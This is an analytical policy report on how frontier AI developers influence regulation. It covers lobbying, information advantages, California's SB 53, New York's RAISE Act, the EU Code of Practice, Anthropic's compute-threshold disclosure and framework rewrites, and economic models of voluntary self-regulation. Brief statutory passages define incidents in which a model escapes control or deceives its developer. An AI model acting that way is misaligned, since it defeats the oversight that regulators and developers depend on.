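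Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of those doubted this was happening. One said developers had yet to turn their models into successful products and so had little to protect. That reason looks much weaker now. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as among the highest-valued startups in history. The other doubter said training runs costing a billion dollars already keep small companies out.

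The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more worried about rules that are too strict. It argues that large developers can use their superior knowledge to shift the burden of a law onto smaller rivals, for example by influencing how the law defines the categories of developer it covers. Safety campaigners who sincerely want regulation would then give the large companies political cover. R Street bases this argument on economic theory and the incentives created by fierce competition, and gives no example of an AI developer doing this.

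Interviews are a sensible way to study how companies exert influence, because most of it happens in private. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. An official who knew only a company's public position would underestimate its bias.

But interviews provide little evidence of how strong each kind of influence is. Information management was mentioned nine times, more than half as often as agenda-setting, but the interviewees had just seen it on a list, and the number of mentions doesn't measure its power. Only two of the interviewees were current or former congressional staff, who would be best placed to know whether missing facts had changed a bill. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many were concerned about its influence. No rules on such models were yet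 being enforced in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the interviewees were partly predicting what would happen.

### What journalists report

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. The researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits. They recorded 249 instances across 89 of the articles.

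Many of these instances have little to do with private knowledge. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common category was "elusion of law", which includes ignoring or misinterpreting existing laws on copyright, privacy, labour and competition. A company that ignores copyright law isn't using technical secrets to influence a rule. Most of these instances also wouldn't count as capture under Wei and colleagues' test unless they led to a policy that harmed the public.

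The list has no separate category for withholding technical information. The closest is "undermining risks/harms", which covers disregarding, hiding or minimising them. Concealing a worrying test result would therefore be counted in the same category as a chief executive publicly dismissing the risks of AI, so the total of 249 doesn't show how often companies exploit an information advantage. Birhane and colleagues also looked at how companies justified their positions, and a less common justification was that lawmakers misunderstand the technology and that companies "are better placed to uncover problems".

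The classification involved a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. They had at least one mechanism in common for another 44, and none for the remaining 35. In one case, a researcher had classified a partnership between the French developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing as economic coercion of a government. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed that classification. They also discussed their other disagreements, and dropped any mechanisms they could not agree on. This probably removed some mistakes, but another team might still reach quite different totals.

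The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. Press reports are also likely to miss the cases that matter most here, because a developer that hid a fact from officials would probably have hidden it from Reuters too.

Wei and colleagues recorded experts' perceptions of influence, and Birhane and colleagues recorded journalists' reports of it. Neither study measured how much a policy changed because officials lacked facts, and Birhane and colleagues state that their results cannot show whether the mechanisms they found affected regulation.

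### What companies tell officials

Public comments are a more direct record because they contain what companies told the government. US agencies generally have to invite comments before they adopt a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI to see whether businesses supplied more evidence than other commenters, as one might expect if companies were trying to overwhelm regulators with technical material.

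In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses, so companies may leave some of the more formal arguments to their associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information it supplies in public comments alone.

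This is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with citations, but it is weaker evidence about private knowledge, because a developer can't cite a source for something it has never published. If it wrote that a proposed test would delay its next model by three months, the claim might influence an official without adding to the citation count. Tran and colleagues suggest that business comments rely more on assertion or on the commenter's own authority. A company would write that way whether it had valuable private information or nothing useful to say.

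The comments also exclude whatever companies said in private meetings, and the business category is much broader than frontier AI developers. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments changed anything, because many of the consultations have not led to a rule. They cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules on all subjects, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a company's evidence at length only to prepare for a lawsuit.

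Governments often make this influence hard to trace. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Companies submitted 24% of the published comments in Australia but only 9% in the US consultation, which concerned models with publicly available weights. Officials in all three countries seemed unresponsive to the comments. Australia also held meetings and town halls but did not release details of who took part. *How is Big Tech influencing AI regulation?* (Vidal, 2025) describes how seven European governments disclosed very little about their contacts with large technology companies, despite more than a year of freedom-of-information requests.

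Congressional hearings are public, but they mostly show how people talk about AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, to identify the dominant assumptions about AI. Such research can show that senators adopted an industry view, but further evidence would be needed to show that they did so because they lacked facts. A senator can accept the view that regulation harms innovation without relying on any company's secrets.

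### How drafts changed in Europe

Successive drafts of a rule are more useful evidence than comments alone because they show what changed after companies objected. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, went through several drafts from September 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 participants, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

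Industry made up roughly 20% of the participants in the talks on the EU's Code of Practice. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* describes civil society groups pressing for stricter and more detailed obligations, while companies called these unfeasible or said they went beyond the AI Act. Anyone can check the second objection by reading the Act, but the drafters would have needed to know a company's costs and engineering to check the first. If they dropped an obligation because a developer called it unfeasible, without being able to tell whether it was, that would be a clear case of private knowledge changing a rule.

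The available accounts of the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice show that companies had good access and used it to complain, but not that they won because of something only they knew. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports the conclusion of two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the code. The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* confirms that model developers were to have dedicated workshops, although the experts leading the drafting also planned extra ones for civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation.

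Technical expertise may have mattered more than confidential information. Some participants complained that the speed of the drafting process and the technical knowledge it required were barriers, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). A campaign group could make up for a lack of technical knowledge by hiring engineers, but those engineers could not tell it what a test would cost Meta. Companies did not get everything they wanted. IAPP reports that industry groups still found the code too restrictive, while safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies.

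A later comparison found a closer match between industry's demands and official proposals. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl examined the Digital Omnibus, a European Commission package that would amend several digital laws, including the AI Act. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the proposals with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and their associations. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* reports that seven of eight major changes closely matched those positions.

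The seven-out-of-eight figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the companies' other demands the Commission rejected. The Commission might also have wanted the same changes for its own reasons. Birhane and colleagues note that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has called for deregulation. Private knowledge could still have played a part. The Good Lobby argues that industry filled the gap left when the Commission skipped public consultations and impact assessments. Officials would normally use an impact assessment to produce their own estimate of what a change would cost, so skipping one would leave them more dependent on companies' figures.

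### Other explanations for industry influence

The most obvious alternative explanation for developers' influence is money. More than 3,500 people lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Bloomberg Government found that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year. Axios reported in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) that Anthropic alone spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, including on AI safety standards.

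Campaign spending is larger still. In February 2026 the political group Leading the Future claimed to have $125 million, much of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that groups backed by Meta and Anthropic planned to spend $65 million and $20 million, respectively. Leading the Future's affiliates opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill. A politician who fears such a campaign might abandon a bill even if they know exactly what it would cost the developers.

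Total lobbying spending doesn't show whether a company gained influence through money or knowledge, because lobbyists also give policymakers information. A company may pay to get a meeting and then persuade policymakers with facts that nobody else there can check. Comparing how the same company fares on different parts of a bill would be more informative. Suppose a developer opposes 20 provisions whose costs only it knows, such as new safety tests, and 20 whose costs anyone can see, such as fixed fees. If it defeats 12 of the first group and 4 of the second, private knowledge probably helped, but if it defeats 8 of each, money or political sympathy would be a better explanation.

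Even a result of 12 and 4 would leave some doubt, because provisions with hidden costs tend to be technical. Voters pay less attention to technical provisions, so lobbying might work better on them for that reason alone. Researchers could check what happens when the hidden costs become public. If the developer then starts losing on those provisions, even though voters pay them no more attention than before, its earlier success probably depended on what officials didn't know.

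Rivalry with China could also lead officials to weaken rules. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States can win an AI "arms race". Birhane and colleagues found that appeals to national interest were among the three most common justifications in the articles they analysed. But many officials worry about China without prompting from AI companies. If that worry drives their decisions, they should become more reluctant to regulate after news of Chinese progress, such as the release of the DeepSeek-R1 model in January 2025, even though American developers' private knowledge has not changed.

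Companies can also threaten to leave. Birhane and colleagues list economic threats against governments among their mechanisms, and cite research on companies that withhold services from places whose rules they dislike. Such threats rely partly on an information advantage, because only the company knows whether it would really leave. Suppose complying with a rule would cost a developer $14 million and leaving the country would cost it $20 million. It would stay, but an official who thought leaving would cost only $10 million might give way. Internal documents could show whether the company had seriously planned to leave. If it had, and officials knew that, the threat worked because of the company's economic importance rather than their ignorance.

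Finally, some officials oppose regulation whatever companies tell them. Birhane and colleagues report that the current US administration has dropped enforcement cases against companies and signed an order against state AI laws. Kroet reported that the US government's mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission to object to the EU code while it was being drafted. If ideology drives policy, policy should change when new people take office, even if developers remain as secretive as before. Officials with similar politics should make different decisions if information matters, depending on whether they can test models themselves or have to take companies' word.

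These explanations can all be true. A legislator might already dislike regulation, worry about China and depend on donors, and also find it useful that nobody can disprove a developer's claim that a test is unaffordable. In that case, better information would remove an excuse but might not change the legislator's vote.

### Information that officials can demand

Officials can demand information from AI developers, so they don't have to rely only on what companies choose to tell them. On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Her source said each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi reported in *The FTC is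 demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that on 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its stock market flotation to investors, the agency also demanded testimony from the company's executives.

The FTC did not need a new AI law or the companies' agreement to issue the subpoenas. Its investigation began under an administration that Birhane and colleagues describe as dropping cases against companies, which suggests that political sympathy for the industry does not fully determine what regulators do. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes the subpoenas as coming amid growing public concern about frontier models.

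But the power to demand documents has limits. The FTC acted after a series of safety incidents had become public, so it already had some idea of what to ask for. A regulator would find it harder to write a subpoena about a problem that nobody outside the company suspects. A subpoena also can't produce a study that the company never did, or a reliable forecast of what a future rule would cost. The incident reports that California requires under SB 53, its frontier AI law, don't cover such costs either.

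The documents could still provide evidence that interviews and news articles cannot. If a company's internal records showed that it considered a safeguard cheap while its lobbyists were telling legislators that it was ruinously expensive, researchers could look at whether the legislators believed the lobbyists and weakened the bill. The FTC or a court would first have to make the records public. Researchers would also need luck, since the FTC is investigating possible harm to consumers and has no particular reason to ask what the companies told legislators about costs.

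## How do developers' own practices become the legal baseline?

A legislator who can't tell how well a safeguard works, or what it costs, can still require companies to do what they have already promised. California did this in 2025 and New York followed, so the compliance baseline in both states is largely a document that each developer writes for itself.

Developers' safety frameworks came before the laws that built on them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as the first of its kind and reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports that 16 companies made a non-binding pledge in Seoul in May 2024 to write such frameworks. In its history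 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says its goal was to offer an example that others might draw on.

California's *SB 53* (2025) made safety frameworks a legal duty. Its findings state that the major developers had already established them "as an industry best practice", but that not all of the developers reported enough to protect the public. New York repeated these findings almost word for word in its law.

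Both states first considered a standard that companies would not write themselves. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a working group. SB 53 carries out that group's recommendations. In its analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047 and its approach "very light-touch".

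New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments removed the ban and, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, replaced much of the bill's text with text from California's law.

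Instead of copying company practice, officials could have used the standard of reasonable care, which courts have long applied and which can be stricter than what an industry normally does. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, a court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radio receivers, although few tug owners supplied them at the time. A similar standard for AI would let a judge find that every developer's framework was too weak. SB 53 leaves ordinary negligence lawsuits in place, but it doesn't let the state penalise a company for having too weak a framework.

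As Hochul's objection indicates, a developer held to reasonable care can't know in advance what a court will consider unreasonable. Most of the people who could write a more specific rule work for developers. Private expertise is therefore a plausible explanation for developers writing their own baseline, but politics may explain just as much, since parts of the industry had lobbied against both earlier bills.

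### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heaviest duties and the civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

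A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

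The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. The act sets no minimum for any of these, so a developer that hired one consultant for a week each year could describe that as its approach to outside assessment. A developer must explain how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but it chooses which ones. It also decides how dangerous a model must be to cross a threshold.

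A company that fails to follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case. This makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. A developer that promises 30 days of testing before each release and stops after 20 has broken the law. A rival that promises "appropriate testing" and stops after five days probably hasn't. The attorney general would have to prove that five days was inappropriate, mostly from the rival's own records.

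The act gives some protection against empty promises. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. Readers could compare two developers' summaries and see which had done less. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

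A developer can rewrite its framework without official approval, and the act doesn't prohibit a weaker version. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer that realises on 28 February that it can't keep its testing promise for a 1 March release could apparently drop the promise that day, release the model on schedule and publish the new framework by 30 March. Its summary for the new model would still have to cover the steps it took to fulfil the framework, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner.

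### How New York and the EU differ

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the rewritten RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, revenue test and ten subjects as California's law. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, whereas California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. New York's wording requires a fuller document but no particular level of safety. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, as in California, but it rises to $3 million for later violations.

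New York goes further than California by creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. Large developers pay the office's costs. The office can write rules to implement the act and may consider extra reporting requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. It could therefore reduce the information gap in ways that SB 53 doesn't provide for. It is less clear whether the office could set a minimum level of safety, because the only additions the act mentions are reporting and publication requirements.

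In the EU, the main document is the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply. Those that refuse, as Meta did, must show compliance in another way. The AI Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

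The code has stricter process requirements than SB 53. Signatories must assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must give the Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each model, and they normally have to involve independent evaluators.

But the code lets developers decide much of how safe their models must be. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers and decides which are acceptable, although it must justify the decision and allow a safety margin. Many duties call for "appropriate" measures. The code also defines best practice as what developers of such models accept as working best, so their own customs help determine what the code requires.

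In practice, the regimes differ in what an official can do about a weak framework. California's attorney general can check whether the company followed it, and New York's office can ask for more information about it. The EU's AI Office can also dispute whether the framework is good enough to satisfy the AI Act, but to win, it needs staff who can argue with the developer's engineers about what is appropriate.

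### The models below the threshold

When California set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, outsiders could only estimate how much computation a closed model had used. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates had typically been too high.

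SB 53 applies to these models only if the total computation used to train them passes the threshold. Developers usually train a model first on a huge body of text and then train it further, for example with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. That total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that used 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations in the first stage and 0.4 × 10²⁶ afterwards would therefore total 1.1 × 10²⁶ and be covered.

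Anthropic's figure also includes the later stages, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform* on the discussion site LessWrong. The company and the statute thus seem to count compute the same way, and Claude models below 10²⁶ are not frontier models under SB 53.

Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough and its statement covered only most of its models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, considers the statement consistent with the company's largest models having used more. But most of the duties apply to individual models. For a model below the threshold, Anthropic doesn't have to apply its legal framework, publish a risk summary at release or report incidents. The whistleblower protections are broader and cover safety staff who warn about catastrophic risk from any of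 the company's general-purpose models.

SB 53 does not specify whether a developer must count failed training runs or the computation that one model uses to produce training data for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan identified both as sources of uncertainty. A developer could interpret these gaps in its own favour, and officials might not know.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's argument from the disclosure that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left July's Hugging Face incident outside regulation. A lower threshold might not have been enough to cover it. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident requires death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in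 that injured nobody may not meet any of these conditions.

Here a private fact determined how far a law reached, since anyone relying on public estimates would have thought SB 53 covered more models than it did. But there is no sign that Anthropic used its secret to obtain a weak rule. The company called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic's training is more efficient, although he can't see the other developers' figures.

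Officials might find this advice more credible than usual, because a company rarely asks for a rule that it expects to burden itself most. They should still consider what Anthropic could gain, since the lower threshold would also bind any rival whose models fall between the two figures. For about six months, officials had the recommendation but not the fact that best supported it. Developers generally keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's had a downside.

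California has a procedure for updating the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which they can't do if only the developer knows how much computation the model used. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

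### When a developer rewrites its framework

On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy had committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

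The gap between the two lists is widest for AI that could greatly accelerate research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, monitor its internal AI development closely, test its safeguards and publish the results. Its detailed safety goals are now in a separate roadmap and are "not hard commitments".

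The new version also added some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. These views are compatible, because breaking a promise can harm people who planned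 around it even if the promise was unwise.

Rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy did not automatically change what Anthropic must do under California law. A footnote in the new policy leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks", and Anthropic had published one for SB 53 in December 2025. The state can penalise the company for failing to follow that framework, but probably not for failing to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy, unless the framework incorporates it. A developer can therefore put its ambitions in a voluntary policy and promise less in the framework that the state enforces, though it can't make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk in either.

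Earlier revisions show why outsiders find such changes hard to judge. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. SB 53 would have allowed both changes. Both may have been sensible, but an official could not tell whether they were justified or merely convenient without knowing how long good tests take and how hard it is to stop a skilled insider.

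Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fourth update since the February rewrite. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Some of these changes reflect real uncertainty. In the February version, Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A legislature that had written detailed tests into law in 2025 might already have needed to replace them.

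### Banks that measure their own risk

Banking regulators have also let companies supply the numbers that determine how strictly a rule applies to them, and economists have measured the effects. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses, and riskier loans require more of it. Under the Basel II rules, which reached European banks in 2007, a bank could estimate its loans' risk with its own models if its supervisor approved them. An ordinary €100 million company loan required €8 million of capital under the standard method. If the bank's model gave the loan half the standard risk weight, the requirement fell to €4 million.

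*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies how German banks adopted these models. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard method at the same time. Comparing the two groups of loans let the researchers separate the effect of the rule from differences between banks and changes in the economy.

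The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based system had lower official risk weights than those under the standard method, yet they defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their models estimated. Large banks gained most from the change. Their capital requirements fell, and they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that still used the standard method.

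Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied large American loans that several banks had made jointly, with each bank reporting its own estimate of the chance that the borrower would default. Since the borrower was the same, differences between the estimates had to come from the banks. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, tended to report lower risk. In a 2014 version of the paper, Plosser and Santos calculated that the gap across a portfolio could reach 1 percentage point, enough to improve the capital ratio on an average loan portfolio by as much as 33%.

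AI developers have a similar opportunity, because they choose the tests and thresholds that determine whether a model needs expensive safeguards. Outsiders would probably find it harder to detect bias in their estimates. Enough loans default each year for researchers to compare the banks' forecasts with the results, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. Supervisors also had to approve the banks' models in advance, while California doesn't require anyone to approve a safety framework. However, developers have to publish their frameworks, so rivals and academics can criticise them.

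Plosser and Santos's method suggests a way to look for bias in AI developers' risk assessments. If several developers assessed the same open-weight model, and the one with the most to lose from a strict threshold consistently found the least danger, officials would have reason to doubt its assessments of its own models.

Banking regulators continued to let banks use their own risk models but limited how much those models could lower capital requirements. In 2017 they agreed to phase in, over several years, a floor of 72.5% of the total that the standard methods would produce. If the standard methods led to a requirement of €8 billion, a bank's own models could reduce it to no lower than €5.8 billion. SB 53 has no such floor. To set one, a legislature would first need a standard method for measuring the risk of an AI model, which no regulator has yet.

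### Would the baseline stay low?

Critics can argue that laws like SB 53 freeze a low standard by approving what companies already do. The danger is more political than legal, because a developer can still raise its own standard. Once a state has an AI safety law, its legislators may feel less pressure to pass a stricter one. New York copied California's text, which shows how a weak standard can spread. SB 53 also overrides new city and county rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk. But the state can still pass stricter laws, and several federal bills are pending.

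Anthropic responds that the law prevents backsliding. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes the company's view that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That is accurate, but a company can still weaken what its framework promises. SB 53 only prevents a large developer from abandoning its framework altogether and requires it to announce any material change. The duty to announce changes adds little for a company that would publish them anyway, as Anthropic did in February, and more for one that would otherwise keep them private.

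The law may improve safety most at the companies that were doing the least. Suppose that without any law, one developer spends $10 million on safety and another spends nothing. A duty to write a framework and follow it might raise the second developer's spending to $3 million. Even if fear of penalties led the first to promise less and cut its spending to $8 million, total spending would rise from $10 million to $11 million. The safety gain could be larger than the increase in spending suggests, because a catastrophe may be most likely to start at the least careful company. It could also be close to zero if that company wrote a framework that required almost nothing.

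Self-written frameworks can also help officials write stricter rules. If four of five developers promise a test, a legislature can require it of all five, and the fifth will struggle to argue that it's impossible. State officials will also start publishing what they learn. California must produce an annual summary of safety incidents from January 2027. New York's annual reports begin a year later and must include any changes to the law that its office recommends.

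Developers can anticipate this, however, like the firm in McCarty's model that holds back from regulating itself. A developer with an expensive safety practice has a reason to leave it out of its legal framework, because officials might treat it as the next legal minimum. The developer could continue the practice under its voluntary policy, but the state could not penalise it for stopping.

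## Why do developers prefer voluntary arrangements, and what have these delivered?

A company that expects a law can sometimes prevent it by doing part of what the law would require. Economists call this pre-emptive self-regulation. Their best-known models of it come from environmental policy, where they wanted to explain why some firms cut pollution that no law yet prohibited.

Suppose a proposed mandate would cost an AI developer 100 and has a 30% chance of passing. The expected cost is 30. If the developer is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome, it will accept a voluntary burden of up to 30 to avert the mandate. A voluntary step that cut the chance of a mandate from 30% to 10% would be worth up to 20 to the developer.

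### What a voluntary promise is worth

Officials must also decide whether a voluntary agreement is worth having. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models how a regulator and a polluter bargain when a law might otherwise pass. It assumes an agreement achieves the same result more cheaply than a law.

In the AI example, suppose that 20 of the mandate's cost of 100 would go on lawyers and paperwork and the other 80 on safety, while all voluntary spending goes on safety. With a 30% chance that the mandate passes, officials who wait for the legislature can expect 0.3 × 80 = 24 of safety. They gain from any agreement that delivers more than 24, and the developer gains from any that costs less than 30. The better bargainer gets most of the difference. Even an agreement worth 30 would deliver far less safety than the 80 from the mandate if it passed. If the mandate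 had a 90% chance, the agreement would fall between 72 and 90, and might produce more safety than the law. Segerson and Miceli likewise find that voluntary agreements can be better or worse for the environment than legislation, depending partly on the strength of the threat and on who has the bargaining power.

This assumes the developer keeps its promise. If officials accept a promise of 28 and the developer delivers half, they get 14 and would have done better to wait.

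In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the threat of regulation comes from citizens, who decide whether to campaign for it. Suppose a campaign would cost them 18 and has a 30% chance of winning a mandate worth 80 to them. The expected gain is 24, so they campaign. But if the developer first voluntarily provides safety worth 21, the mandate would add only 59. The expected gain from campaigning falls to 17.7, below the cost of 18, so the citizens don't campaign. Both sides are better off, because the developer has spent 21 to avoid an expected cost of 30, and the public has safety worth 21 instead of an expected net gain of 6 from campaigning. Using American data on toxic chemicals, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that firms reduced their releases when membership of conservation groups rose, which they treated as a sign of a growing threat.

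Private knowledge can make a mandate seem less necessary and so less likely. Suppose a developer has a worrying test result that would raise the chance of a mandate to 60% if it became public. The developer would accept a burden of up to 60 if the result were public, but only up to 30 while it stays private. If citizens also think the mandate is worth only 50 because they don't know about the danger, they won't campaign for it, since a campaign costs 18 and has an expected gain of 15. The developer then doesn't have to offer them anything.

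A developer can also reduce the burden that officials ask for by overstating what safety measures cost. Suppose officials know it would accept a burden of 30 and are considering three measures that cost 10 each. If they knew those costs, they could ask for all three. If the developer persuades them that each costs 30, they will ask for one, and the developer will spend 10. Officials could still ask for all three, but the developer might refuse as a bluff, and they would risk losing the agreement. Together, the hidden test result and the inflated costs leave the developer spending 10 when well-informed officials could have asked for 60.

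Self-regulation can also give information away, which is why the firm in McCarty's model holds back from it.

### Do developers really prefer them?

Direct evidence of developers' motives is thin. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) reports that Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks American developers will probably volunteer for government testing, if only to forestall more invasive regulation. This is an analyst's prediction, although the theoretical models would lead us to expect the same. Developers have other reasons to take part. In *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster tells them that early engagement could build their credibility with national security agencies and let them influence which partners get early access to new AI models.

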